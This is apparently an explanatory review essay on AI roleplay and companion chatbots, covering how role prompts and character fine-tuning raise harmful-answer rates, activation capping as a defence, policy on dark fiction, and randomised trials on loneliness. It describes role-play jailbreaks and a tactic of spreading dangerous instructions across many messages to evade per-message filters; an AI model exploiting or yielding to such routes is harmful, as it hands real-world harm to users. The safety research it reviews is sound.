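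These results are promising, but the role-play score is crude. It measures how much wording a reply shares with a reference answer, which is weak evidence of whether Gaston is fun to talk to. All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The experiment also trains a separate model for each character, unlike most platforms. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is impractical when users create the characters, so services like Character.AI define them with a prompt. A platform is more likely to fine-tune one model for roleplay in general, and this experiment doesn't show how much that would reduce safety.

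### The effect of the role

Giving a model a role can make it answer harmful questions more often, even without fine-tuning. Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw this early in their long dialogues. *The Assistant Axis* partly explains what happens inside the model.

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers as the model writes. The researchers recorded these numbers while three open-weight models answered the same questions, first in 275 different roles and then as themselves. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant to get a direction, the assistant axis, along which they could place any reply. Consultants and reviewers are close to the assistant's end, and ghosts and bards are far from it. A very similar pattern appeared in a version of Google's Gemma 2 without any assistant training, so the model had probably learned it from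 ordinary text.

To test whether distance from the assistant leads to harm, the researchers opened each conversation with a role and an innocent question, then asked a harmful one. They used 2,750 openings and 440 harmful questions. The further a model was from the assistant after the opening, the more often it answered the harmful questions. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation between openings. Much of the rest presumably depends on which character the model is playing. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing demons gave more harmful answers.

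The researchers also intervened directly. Pushing the models' activity towards the assistant's end reduced harmful answers, and the models mostly redirected the conversation instead of refusing. A gentler version, called activation capping, acts only when a model moves too far away:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the list of numbers, *v* is the axis, scaled to length one, *h·v* is the model's position along the axis, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. The formula raises any position below *τ* to *τ* and leaves the rest unchanged. In the two models tested, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on role prompts designed to elicit them, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

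None of those tests measured how well the model could play a character, which is the obvious concern for a roleplay service. The cap was set at roughly the assistant's usual position, so it limited how far the models could move away from that position, as they do when they play a character convincingly. In one replayed conversation, a capped model still accepted the part of a criminal but steered the user towards legal alternatives, which might not suit someone writing crime fiction.

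A kind character is not reliably safe either. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested Character.AI with simulated users in crisis, and harmful replies were common whether the character was a bully, a friend or a therapist. This again suggests that the model and the platform's rules contribute to harmful replies, as well as the role.

A role can also make a model safer. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, fine-tuned models to take on the values of a fictional person who is honest, kind and principled. They report that this made most of the models harder to manipulate than ordinary safety training did, while reducing refusals of harmless requests.

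### Why safety-trained models play villains badly

If character training weakens safety, safety training might also weaken characters. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked 18 models to play 800 characters from existing stories, with 200 at each of four moral levels. A model judge looked for lines that didn't fit the character and rated each fault from 1 to 5. The score was:

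score = 5 − 0.5 × (sum of the ratings) − 0.1 × (worst rating) + 0.15 × (number of lines spoken)

A character with four lines and two faults, rated 3 and 2, would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8. Heroes averaged 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, selfish characters 2.71 and villains 2.62, so most of the drop came between flawed and selfish characters. The gap between heroes and villains is 0.59, about the deduction for one extra minor fault per performance, so the effect is consistent but modest.

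In one scene, a scheming fairy queen tries to persuade a suspicious king to let her into his tower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote this as a shouting match with threats and insults. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, wrote a tense exchange in which both characters revealed little. Yi and colleagues argue that safety training discourages deceit more than it discourages crude aggression, so models replace scheming with anger.

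The study's evidence for this explanation is mixed. Deceitful, hypocritical and selfish villains lost the most points, but loyal heroes lost slightly more than manipulative villains, and safety training doesn't discourage loyalty. Claude models ranked between 10th and 16th as villains despite being among the best general chatbots, which fits the explanation. But DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 Max ranked lowest, and the study didn't measure how strictly any of the models refuse. The rarity of villains, who made up less than 3% of the characters in the original collection, doesn't explain the results well either, because the models played selfish characters badly even though these were more common than heroes.

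Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They wrote 211 detailed character profiles, about half of them immoral, and gave them to five open-weight models. It made little difference whether a character was famous or invented, or whether the profile was a structured list or ordinary prose, but the character's morality mattered in every model. In stories with three characters, scores were 17 to 24% lower when at least two of the characters were immoral.

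The researchers then rewrote profiles to reverse the characters' morals. Turning good characters bad lowered scores by up to 22 points, while turning bad ones good raised them by at most 3.5. The 22-point drop is more than twice the gap between the original moral and immoral characters in the same model, so the rewriting probably made some profiles less coherent as well as less moral. But changing only a character's motives produced about half of the full effect, which suggests that the models have particular difficulty with bad intentions.

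Jun and colleagues also compared OLMo 3.1 32B before and after preference training, in which a model learns to favour the kind of answer that people rate more highly. The gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.5 points to 7.6. On the part of the score that measures faithfulness to the profile, immoral characters fell from 13.4 to 7.0, while moral ones rose slightly. Because the model was otherwise the same, this is the best evidence that preference training makes villains less convincing. But the training is only part of the explanation, because more than half of the final gap existed before it.

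### Must fidelity and safety conflict?

*The Rise of Darkness* (2025) describes a trade-off between safety and the richness of a character. Current models show both sides of it, since character training reduced refusals and preference training produced weaker villains. But the size of the trade-off depends on the method, and a model can improve on one side without losing as much on the other.

SaRFT restored most of the lost refusals without measurably worsening role-play. Jun and colleagues instead tried to make models play immoral characters more faithfully, by strengthening the parts of a character's profile that the model neglected as it wrote. Faithfulness to the profile rose from 6.4 to 14.4 in one model and from 15.8 to 24.4 in another. The share of the first model's villain lines flagged by a separate safety model rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, which is still very low. Most of what makes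 a fictional villain convincing therefore seems not to be dangerous to anyone outside the story.

That finding applies to stories that models wrote with one another, with no user trying to get dangerous information out of the villain. The safety model judged lines one at a time. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user could exploit a more faithful villain and that their test would miss persuasion that builds up over a long conversation.

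A better approach may be to separate what the character does in the story from how it responds to the person playing. *The Rise of Darkness* proposes adjusting the balance between safety and role-play according to how risky a request is when combined with a particular character. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) includes a simpler written rule for a lich-king, an undead sorcerer. He stays in character through ordinary fictional conflict, but must de-escalate at once if the player uses a safeword, asks to stop, says they are under 18 or shows real distress. People run intense roleplay with one another in a similar way. The rule gives the villain a lot of freedom, but it depends on the model recognising distress that a user may never state plainly.

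This separation is harder to make for a companion, because the user is also a character in the story. If a possessive partner begs the user not to go out with friends, the user may really stay at home. A devoted friend who supports every decision may also be faithful to the character card, but in the Character.AI test that kind of support was often what made a reply harmful.

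## When is harmful content in fiction harmful in fact?

Most violent or sexual fiction is harmless because its events aren't real, whether a person or a model writes it. The exceptions are stories that have effects outside the fiction. A character can give instructions that work in real life, a scene can sexualise a child or target a real person, and a user can take a character's words as sincere.

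### The case for fiction without refusals

Crime, war, abuse and sex are ordinary subjects of literature. The collection of existing stories that Yi and colleagues used to test how well models play villains gives a rough idea of how common dark material is. A model labelled 47% of the collection's 23,191 scenes as negative in tone and 32% as positive. About 30% of the 54,591 character portrayals were of selfish people or villains. An assistant that wrote only about kind people in pleasant situations would be no use for much of this fiction.

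A refusal is needless when the story contains nothing that anyone could misuse. The writer then has to rephrase the request, soften the scene or give up on it. There is little evidence on how often this happens. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, contains complaints that ChatGPT won't write the adult fiction the company had promised. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, acknowledges that many users and developers supported a "grown-up mode". Both show demand, but complaints can't be used to estimate the share of requests that fail, because people seldom post about those that succeed.

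Even a good count of refusals would leave out some of the damage, because a model can do what the writer asked but do it badly, for example by turning a scheming villain into a shouting one.

The case for erotic fiction rests more on adults' freedom to choose. An adult can buy an erotic novel without giving a reason, and a private story written by a model involves no performer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended plans for erotica in ChatGPT by saying the company is "not the elected moral police of the world". Altman compared the plan to R-rated films, which adults can watch while younger people are protected. The comparison is imperfect because a ratings board watches the finished film, but nobody checks a roleplay scene before the user reads it. This lack of review is a good reason to limit what the model may write in an erotic scene, though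 it does little to justify banning erotica.

### Instructions that a reader could follow

The fictional frame is the shared understanding that the words belong to a story and nobody sincerely means them. It removes harms that depend on belief. If a villain calls the hero worthless, the user doesn't conclude that anyone real thinks so. But instructions in a story still work for anyone who follows them, no matter which character gives them.

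Suppose a countess poisons a duke at dinner. In one version, she tips powder from a ring into his wine, and his doctor blames his heart. In another, she names a substance the reader could buy, gives the amount that would kill a man of his size and explains how to escape detection. Both versions depict a poisoning, but only the second would help someone commit one. A simple test is whether a usable procedure remains after the characters and dialogue are deleted.

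The *Model Spec* makes a similar distinction. It prohibits detailed, actionable steps for activities that could seriously harm people, whatever the context. For example, the model may describe methamphetamine and its dangers in general terms but may not give quantities or temperatures. Under this rule, a model could make the first dinner scene as cruel as the author wanted.

Most fiction loses little from this restriction, since few readers could check the dose and the author can invent the poison. Writers of technically exact thrillers do lose something, and they could fairly point out that libraries already hold much of the information. OpenAI accepts a limited version of that argument, and lets the model translate a text or correct its grammar even if the text contains dangerous material, because the user already has it. But the model may not fill in missing steps or refine the details,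 so it could copy-edit a thriller that described a real method but couldn't correct the dose. This distinction is sensible because a model, unlike a library book, can answer follow-up questions.

Long roleplay makes the rule harder to apply. The countess might name the substance on Monday, mention the amount on Wednesday, and on Friday explain how she hid it. The chat as a whole would then contain a procedure, but a filter that checked one message at a time would miss it because no single reply contained all the steps.

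### Sexual content involving minors

Suppose a novelist is writing a scene in which a forty-year-old woman tells her sister that a teacher abused her when she was thirteen. The scene can convey her fear, her sister's disbelief and the effect on her later life without describing the child sexually. If the novelist then asks for the abuse itself as a sexual scene, the model should decline, even if the scene is called a flashback. The *Model Spec* includes a similar case, in which the model declines to write a sexual story about a high-school freshman and a teacher but offers a story about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences instead.

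People disagree about whether sexual text about fictional children endangers real ones. Older reporting by Fortune includes experts' warnings that it may, as well as the opposing view that it may give some people a less harmful outlet. A ban is justified even without an answer, because the potential harm is severe and a ban restricts literature very little. Writers can still produce serious fiction about abuse.

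Roleplay also carries a risk that novels don't, because the user playing a young character may be a child. The age on a character card doesn't show the user's age. If the user is fourteen, a real child is taking part in a sexual conversation, even though the events in it are invented.

UpGuard (2025), a security company, came across erotic roleplay while studying llama.cpp, a free program for running open-weight models. In March 2025, about 400 llama.cpp servers were reachable from the internet, and 117 of them let anyone read the text people had sent to the model. Fifty of those showed only a standard test question, and 44 showed nothing. Three held long erotic roleplays, which were probably separate projects because each server ran a different model.

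UpGuard recorded the text on two of those three servers once a minute for 24 hours, without sending anything to the models. It removed duplicates, which left 952 messages, and grouped those that shared their first 100 characters into 108 scenarios. Five scenarios involved children, and some of the text described sexual activity by fictional children aged 7 to 12. WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) reported the same research and said the leak was happening almost in real time.

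Five out of 108 is 4.6%, but data from one day on two badly configured servers can't give a rate for roleplay in general. The count of scenarios is also approximate, because two different stories that began with the same standing instructions would count as one. The 952 is a minimum, because anything that appeared and vanished between two recordings wasn't counted. The study is good evidence that people use privately run models to sexualise children, but it doesn't reliably measure how many do.

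Sexual content involving minors also appears outside private servers. Krebs on Security (2024) described a sex-chat service that ran on stolen access to commercial models and whose conversations sometimes turned to child sexual abuse. Fortune found more than 500 scenarios sexualising minors on Chub AI, a character platform that Wei and colleagues later reported had 10.6 million monthly visits. Fortune's figure may be out of date, but the scenarios were public, so the platform could have found them without reading anyone's chats.

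In November 2026, OpenAI released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, along with measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* also offers practical guidance to other developers. Tools like these could help a platform that wants to enforce its rules, but someone who runs a model on a private server can leave them out.

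### Sexual and defamatory stories about real people

A real person who appears in a story may not have agreed to be in it, and the story can harm them. Suppose a user asks a gossip-columnist character to claim that a real, named dentist in the user's town steals from patients. The user knows the accusation is invented, but if they post the reply without the rest of the chat, other readers may believe it and the dentist may lose patients. Using an invented name removes this harm and leaves the rest of the story unchanged.

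A sexual scene about the same dentist could humiliate or harass them even if every reader knew it was fiction. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) cover this kind of harm separately from deception. They ban defamation and non-consensual intimate content, and a separate clause bans using someone's likeness without consent in ways that "could confuse authenticity". A clearly labelled erotic story might not break that clause, since it would fool nobody, but it could still count as non-consensual intimate content.

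Satire should be restricted less. A sketch in which a president hides from a goose contains no factual accusation, and a ban on real people in fiction would also rule out most political comedy and historical novels. The difficult case is an erotic story about a celebrity that a user keeps private. It is hard to identify a victim if nobody else reads the story, but the exposed servers show that users can't count on it staying private. And once someone publishes a character on a platform, it is immediately available to every other user.

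### Statements that the user takes as sincere

Suppose a user is playing a starship captain and asks the ship's doctor whether the captain can stop taking some tablets. The doctor says yes, and the story continues. The next evening, the user writes that they have stopped taking their own tablets and asks whether that's all right. If the doctor gives the same answer, the user may come to real harm.

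Whether harmful content in fiction is harmful in fact depends on how likely the user is to act on it outside the story. Sometimes the user makes this obvious by mentioning a real prescription or writing "honestly". At other times the conversation shifts gradually from the story to the user's real life. With a companion, people usually play themselves, so a question about whether to leave a job or a husband may be sincere from the first message.

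OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbid users to state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials. This rule is sensible for a "therapist" whom people consult about their own lives. Applied literally, it would also stop a doctor in a hospital drama from mentioning medical school, so anyone applying it needs to distinguish the character's qualifications from the chatbot's.

The same distinction applies to claims of consciousness. Androids that plead for their lives are common in science fiction. But if a user asks a companion whether deleting it would hurt, and it says it is terrified, the user may feel unable to leave. The character card may well call for that answer, so the answer isn't good evidence about whether the model has experiences.

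*OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that the teenage version of ChatGPT, launched in August 2026, isn't allowed to suggest that it is conscious or has personal feelings for the user. Elgan considers this an admission that OpenAI knows the adult version is harmful and knows how to make it safer. The restriction does suggest that OpenAI can limit such claims, but it doesn't show how much they harm adults. A company may also reasonably take precautions for a fourteen-year-old that it wouldn't impose on everyone.

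### What providers allow

OpenAI's rules for users are looser than its rules for the model. The *Usage policies* that took effect on 20 November 2026 contain no general ban on erotica about consenting adults. They do ban sexualising anyone under 18, and they ban using the service for sexual violence, with no explanation of how that applies to a novel about rape. The rules on teenagers' use also prohibit "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". Given where it appears, the phrase probably refers to the age of the user, and read literally it could ban even fantasy combat in a sixteen-year-old's roleplay. It could also be read to cover an adult's war story about a child soldier.

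The *Model Spec* is more relevant to what ChatGPT will write. Its October 2025 version treats the main kinds of content as follows.

| Content | General rule for the model | Does a fictional purpose change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Erotica | Don't write it | Yes, in an appropriate artistic context |
| Extreme gore | Don't write it | Yes, in an appropriate artistic context |
| Gratuitous abuse of individuals | Avoid it | Yes, if the user explicitly asks and no other rule forbids it |
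| Hateful content about protected groups | Don't write it | The stated exceptions are for critical, analytical or educational depictions |
| Actionable steps for serious harm | Don't provide them | No |
| Sexual content involving minors | Don't write it | No |

The artistic exception for erotica is narrow. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the correct response is a story without explicit detail. The rule on hateful content could also cause problems for a novelist. A racist character's dialogue might count as critical depiction in a novel about segregation, but the model would have to infer that from the context.

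OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. A new subsection explains how the model should use conversations and memories to work out what a person wants. That could help with fiction, because ten chapters of a novel are good evidence that the next one is also fiction.

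The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found that the most serious prohibitions had not changed and that the document as a whole was similar in philosophy and practice. The table is therefore probably still a fair guide, though OpenAI may have changed individual rules.

In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that AI should let people create "without arbitrary restrictions". Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, quotes that month's *Model Spec* as prohibiting only sexual content involving minors, whereas OpenAI had previously prohibited all sexual content. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI described the change as a move away from "AI paternalism".

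Altman announced erotica for verified adults that October, and Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reported that an "adult mode" was planned for early 2026. By September 2026, after repeated delays, the project had no release date and the existing limits on erotica still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

Anthropic's ban on sexually explicit content, as the company described it in 2025, is stricter than OpenAI's rules. Many character platforms allow such content. Some label the characters they expect to produce it and let users hide them from the listings, according to Wei and colleagues. This gives adults a choice, but the label applies to the whole character, so a platform can't use it to identify scenes that involve a real person or give usable instructions.

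### A strict line or a loose one

The best argument for strict rules is that a provider can't see who is asking or why, and anyone can claim a request is for fiction. OpenAI uses this reasoning to limit political persuasion. If the model wrote tailored arguments for anyone who said they wanted their own mind changed, a campaigner could get them by pretending to be a voter. Scale is another reason for caution. If one in 100,000 of a service's 300 million users meant to misuse a story, that would be 3,000 people.

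The best argument for allowing dark subjects in fiction is that banning them mostly stops people who mean no harm. Refusing to write a murder mystery doesn't prevent murders, and a model can write one without describing a working poison. Broad refusals may also push adults towards services that have poor security and no limits on content about minors or real people. The exposed servers are consistent with this, though nobody knows why their users chose them.

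The strict argument is convincing for instructions and for sexual content involving minors, where someone could get something dangerous by falsely claiming to write fiction, and refusing does little harm to the story. It is much weaker for violence without usable instructions and for sex between invented adults, because someone who lies to get such a scene gets only the scene. The main remaining worry is that the reader may be a child, which a provider can address by checking ages without refusing adults.

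Neither kind of line works well for statements that the user takes as sincere. The ship's doctor can give the same answer on two evenings and do harm only on the second, because of what the user has just revealed about their own life. A rule about permitted subjects can't replace attention to what the user reveals.

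## Do companions relieve loneliness or deepen it?

Talking to a chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. But in most trials lasting two to four weeks, people who chatted every day ended up about as lonely as people who did something else, such as playing word games. People who use chatbots a lot tend to be lonelier than people who use them a little, and it's unclear how much of the difference the chatbots cause. Participants in nearly all the trials were adults paid to chat for a few minutes a day, so the trials provide little evidence about people who spend every evening with a companion.

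### Why surveys of users can't settle the question

Suppose only lonely people get a companion, and it lowers each user's loneliness from 60 to 55 on a 100-point scale. If non-users average 40, a survey will find that users are 15 points lonelier, even though the companion helped every user.

Surveys can also make companions look better than they are, because people who get nothing out of an app tend to delete it. App reviews have the same problem. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) that 19.5% of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. The Replika reviews that mentioned it averaged 4.73 stars, and the others averaged 3.96. Replika may relieve loneliness, or lonely people may be more generous reviewers, and the researchers warn against treating the ratings as proof of an effect.

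A randomised trial avoids both problems because researchers decide at random who uses the companion. The groups then start out similar on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from what they were assigned to do.

### Relief after fifteen minutes

De Freitas and colleagues ran such a trial with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people to do small online tasks. Participants spent 15 minutes either chatting with an AI companion or another participant, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the AI but believed it was a person. The companion was an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, instructed to be a talkative and interesting character called Jessie. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after.

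| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| AI posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

The effect size is the change divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. An effect of 0.25 would move a person in the middle of a group of 100 past about ten of the others.

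The companion clearly reduced loneliness more than doing nothing did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The evidence that it helped more than watching YouTube is weaker. Loneliness fell by 3.7 points more with the companion, but the published statistics imply a margin of error of nearly 5 points. The researchers also excluded 305 of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misremembering the order of the questions, though the results held when those people were included.

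In a second trial, people talked to a companion every day for a week, and their loneliness again fell after the conversations. De Freitas (2026) notes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that this relief did not build up from day to day. A further experiment, which compared the companion with an assistant that showed no empathy, suggested that companions help mainly by making people feel heard, and that other aspects of the conversation's quality matter less.

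### Two to six weeks of daily use

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested a commercial companion for longer. They assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Participants uploaded screenshots to prove they had done the task, and 155 of them finished.

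The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a score for how satisfied people are with their relationships and social life. This rules out a large effect but not a small one. With about 78 people in each group, a trial has a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, which is nearly twice the immediate effect that De Freitas and colleagues measured.

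Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than people who played word games, both after one week and after two. On day 7, they averaged 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. The difference had disappeared by day 21. The early difference might mean that the chatbot encouraged people to see their friends, or that it left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

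People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but their social health scores were no better than those of people who saw it as a machine. This is another reason to be careful with testimonials, since someone can sincerely believe a companion has improved their social life when a questionnaire shows no sign of it.

Four weeks after the trial, 40 of the 65 word-game players who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept playing, while 14 of the 65 Replika users said they had kept chatting. So the games were more habit-forming, at least for people who hadn't chosen either activity. Word games are a tough comparison for Replika, because a new puzzle every day gives players a good reason to come back. The follow-up also shows that a survey of current users could be misleading, because it would have reached the 14 people who kept using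 Replika and missed the 51 who stopped.

The main trial published in 2026, *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues), studied 296 students in their first semester of university. For two weeks, each student texted every day with a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and Sam was no more effective than the journal.

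De Freitas objects that the students paired with a person had met that person briefly face to face, and that it's unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The first objection matters more, because a student at the same university could become a real friend or introduce you to people who do, and this possibility may be a large part of what helped. That would still be an advantage of people over chatbots, but it wouldn't show that people are better at texting.

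Two other studies were more favourable to chatbots. De Freitas describes a six-week trial in which college students assigned to a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who weren't assigned the app. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study in which Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to talk to a general assistant about personal matters for ten minutes a day, while another 60 used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and came to enjoy time with other people more. Neither study gave its comparison group a new daily activity, so some of the benefit may come from having something to do or from taking part.

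### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an engaging one, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked.

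Loneliness fell slightly over the four-week trial, and so did the time people spent socialising. Guingrich and Graziano point out that everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so both might have fallen without it. The trial can compare ways of using ChatGPT, but it can't show whether using it is better than not using it. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but also tended to make them less emotionally dependent.

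The trial's best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. These associations were small, and they aren't randomised evidence, because participants chose how long to use ChatGPT beyond a five-minute minimum. Some may have talked to it for longer because they were having a bad month.

### When the model tries to form a relationship

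*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, with 2,028 adults chosen to match the UK population by age, gender and race. Participants talked to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% finished.

The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to set how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, at five levels. At the warm end, it joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user's life. At the cold end, it was formal and impersonal. Because the adjustment was internal rather than in a prompt, participants couldn't undo it by asking the model to act like a friend. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to talk about their emotional lives or debate UK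 policy, and randomized whether the model received summaries of their earlier conversations.

The warmer models did not make people less lonely. On a combined measure of loneliness and social connection, people who used relationship-seeking models scored 0.04 standard deviations better than people who used relationship-avoiding ones, with a plausible range from 0.02 worse to 0.10 better. The two groups had nearly identical scores for mood, anxiety and general wellbeing. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects of a model's warmth over four weeks.

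People nevertheless became more attached to the warmer models. On 100-point scales, they were 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, felt 10 points better understood, and were 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. These effects were strongest at a moderate level of warmth. The pleasure of talking to warm models wore off over time. They were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, partly because people grew to like the cold ones.

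People who talked about their emotional lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. To see whether this was actual harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who'd had a single session with the model and then nothing for a month. The people who talked about their emotions were no worse off than this group, and those who debated policy were slightly better off. So talking about feelings probably did no harm, and debating policy may have helped slightly. This comparison is less reliable than the others, though, because people weren't randomly assigned to the single-session study.

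### People who already use companions

Trials give chatbots to people who may not want one. Studies of existing users avoid this, but they have the problems described above.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, in *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. How much people used the chatbots did not directly predict loneliness. Personality, social network size and problematic use were better predictors. The researchers sorted users into seven types and argue that similar habits can go with very different results. Some people gained social confidence, while others seemed at risk of withdrawing further. The average effect could therefore be close to zero even if companions affect some people a lot. But the types come from a single survey, so they describe who was doing well at the time and can't show that the companion was responsible.

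*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year. It surveyed 1,182 American adults who had used the platform for more than a month, 439 of whom answered again. In the original group, 59% were in a romantic relationship, contrary to the stereotype of the isolated single user. Among the 331 who still used chatbots at the end, 42% described their characters as something like a supportive companion, 41% as a tool or assistant, and only about 4% as a romantic or intimate partner.

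In Zhang and colleagues' study, people who used the characters intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later and to share more about themselves. People who were still heavily involved after a year reported slightly lower wellbeing, and less time spent with other people in person statistically accounted for part of that link. Intensive use at the start did not predict lower wellbeing a year later once the researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the start and use at the end.

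The size of this route is the product of its two steps. An increase of one standard deviation in the intensity of chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

That is very small, less than a third of the whole link. The rest, about −0.06, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The direction is also uncertain, because the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and wellbeing. The data would look much the same whether people saw friends less because they were busy with a character or started talking to a character after their friends moved away.

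Dropout is another worry. More than 60% of the original participants didn't return, mostly because they had left the survey site, and the most intensive users were among the least likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't show what happened to the people who left. An earlier study by members of the same team combined a survey of Character.AI users with chats that some of them donated. It also found lower wellbeing among people who used characters for companionship, but it surveyed them only once.

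Folk and Dunn, two psychologists, have better evidence on whether chatbot use or loneliness comes first. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes their 2026 study, which surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. More chatbot use was followed by more loneliness, and more loneliness was followed by more use. Folk told 404 Media that this suggests a feedback loop but did not call it a spiral, because other changes in a person's life could cause both. Someone who loses a job, for example, may well become lonelier and also have more time to chat.

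### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the trials are arranged by what the chatbot was up against.

| Trial | Length | Chatbot | Compared with | Loneliness in the chatbot group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | GPT-3 companion | Doing nothing | Lower |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | GPT-3 companion | Talking to a stranger | Similar |
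| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | Supportive AI friend | Writing a journal | Similar |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | Supportive AI friend | Texting a fellow student | Higher |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Replika | Word games | Similar |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warm Llama model | Cold Llama model | Similar |

Whether a companion helps someone probably depends on what it replaces. A chatbot looks best compared with sitting alone, about average compared with another pleasant activity, and worst compared with talking to a person who might become a friend. Someone housebound and awake at three in the morning may otherwise do nothing, while a new student in a hall of residence might otherwise knock on a neighbour's door.

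Length of use also matters, mainly because it affects when researchers ask people how they feel. De Freitas and colleagues asked straight after a conversation, while researchers in the longer trials asked how people had been feeling in general. Relief that lasts for an evening would show up in the first kind of trial but barely in the second. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better right after talking to an AI. In the UK trial, people's mood also rose after each conversation, slightly more with warm models than with cold ones, although the lift shrank over the month. Temporary relief has some value, but it becomes a problem if it replaces something that would have helped for longer.

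The type of system seems to matter less than one might expect. Replika is a dedicated companion, Sam was built to be an ideal friend, and the UK trial used a general-purpose model, yet none produced a clear lasting benefit over another activity. But no trial directly compared a companion app with a general assistant over several weeks, so a moderate difference between them could have gone unnoticed.

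The hardest difference to account for is that some people chose a companion and others were assigned one. Someone who has spent months with a favourite character may benefit more than a paid participant who spends ten minutes with an unfamiliar one, but may also be harmed more. Assigned users had little reason to cancel an evening with friends, so the trials can't rule out the displacement that Zhang and colleagues suspect among heavy users. Nobody has randomly assigned people to hours of use a day, and doing so ethically would be hard.

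Current evidence is strong that companions briefly relieve loneliness, and fairly strong that using them for a few minutes a day neither cures nor causes loneliness in the average adult. Several studies suggest that heavy use makes people lonelier, but all of them are open to the same objection.

### How researchers measure dependence

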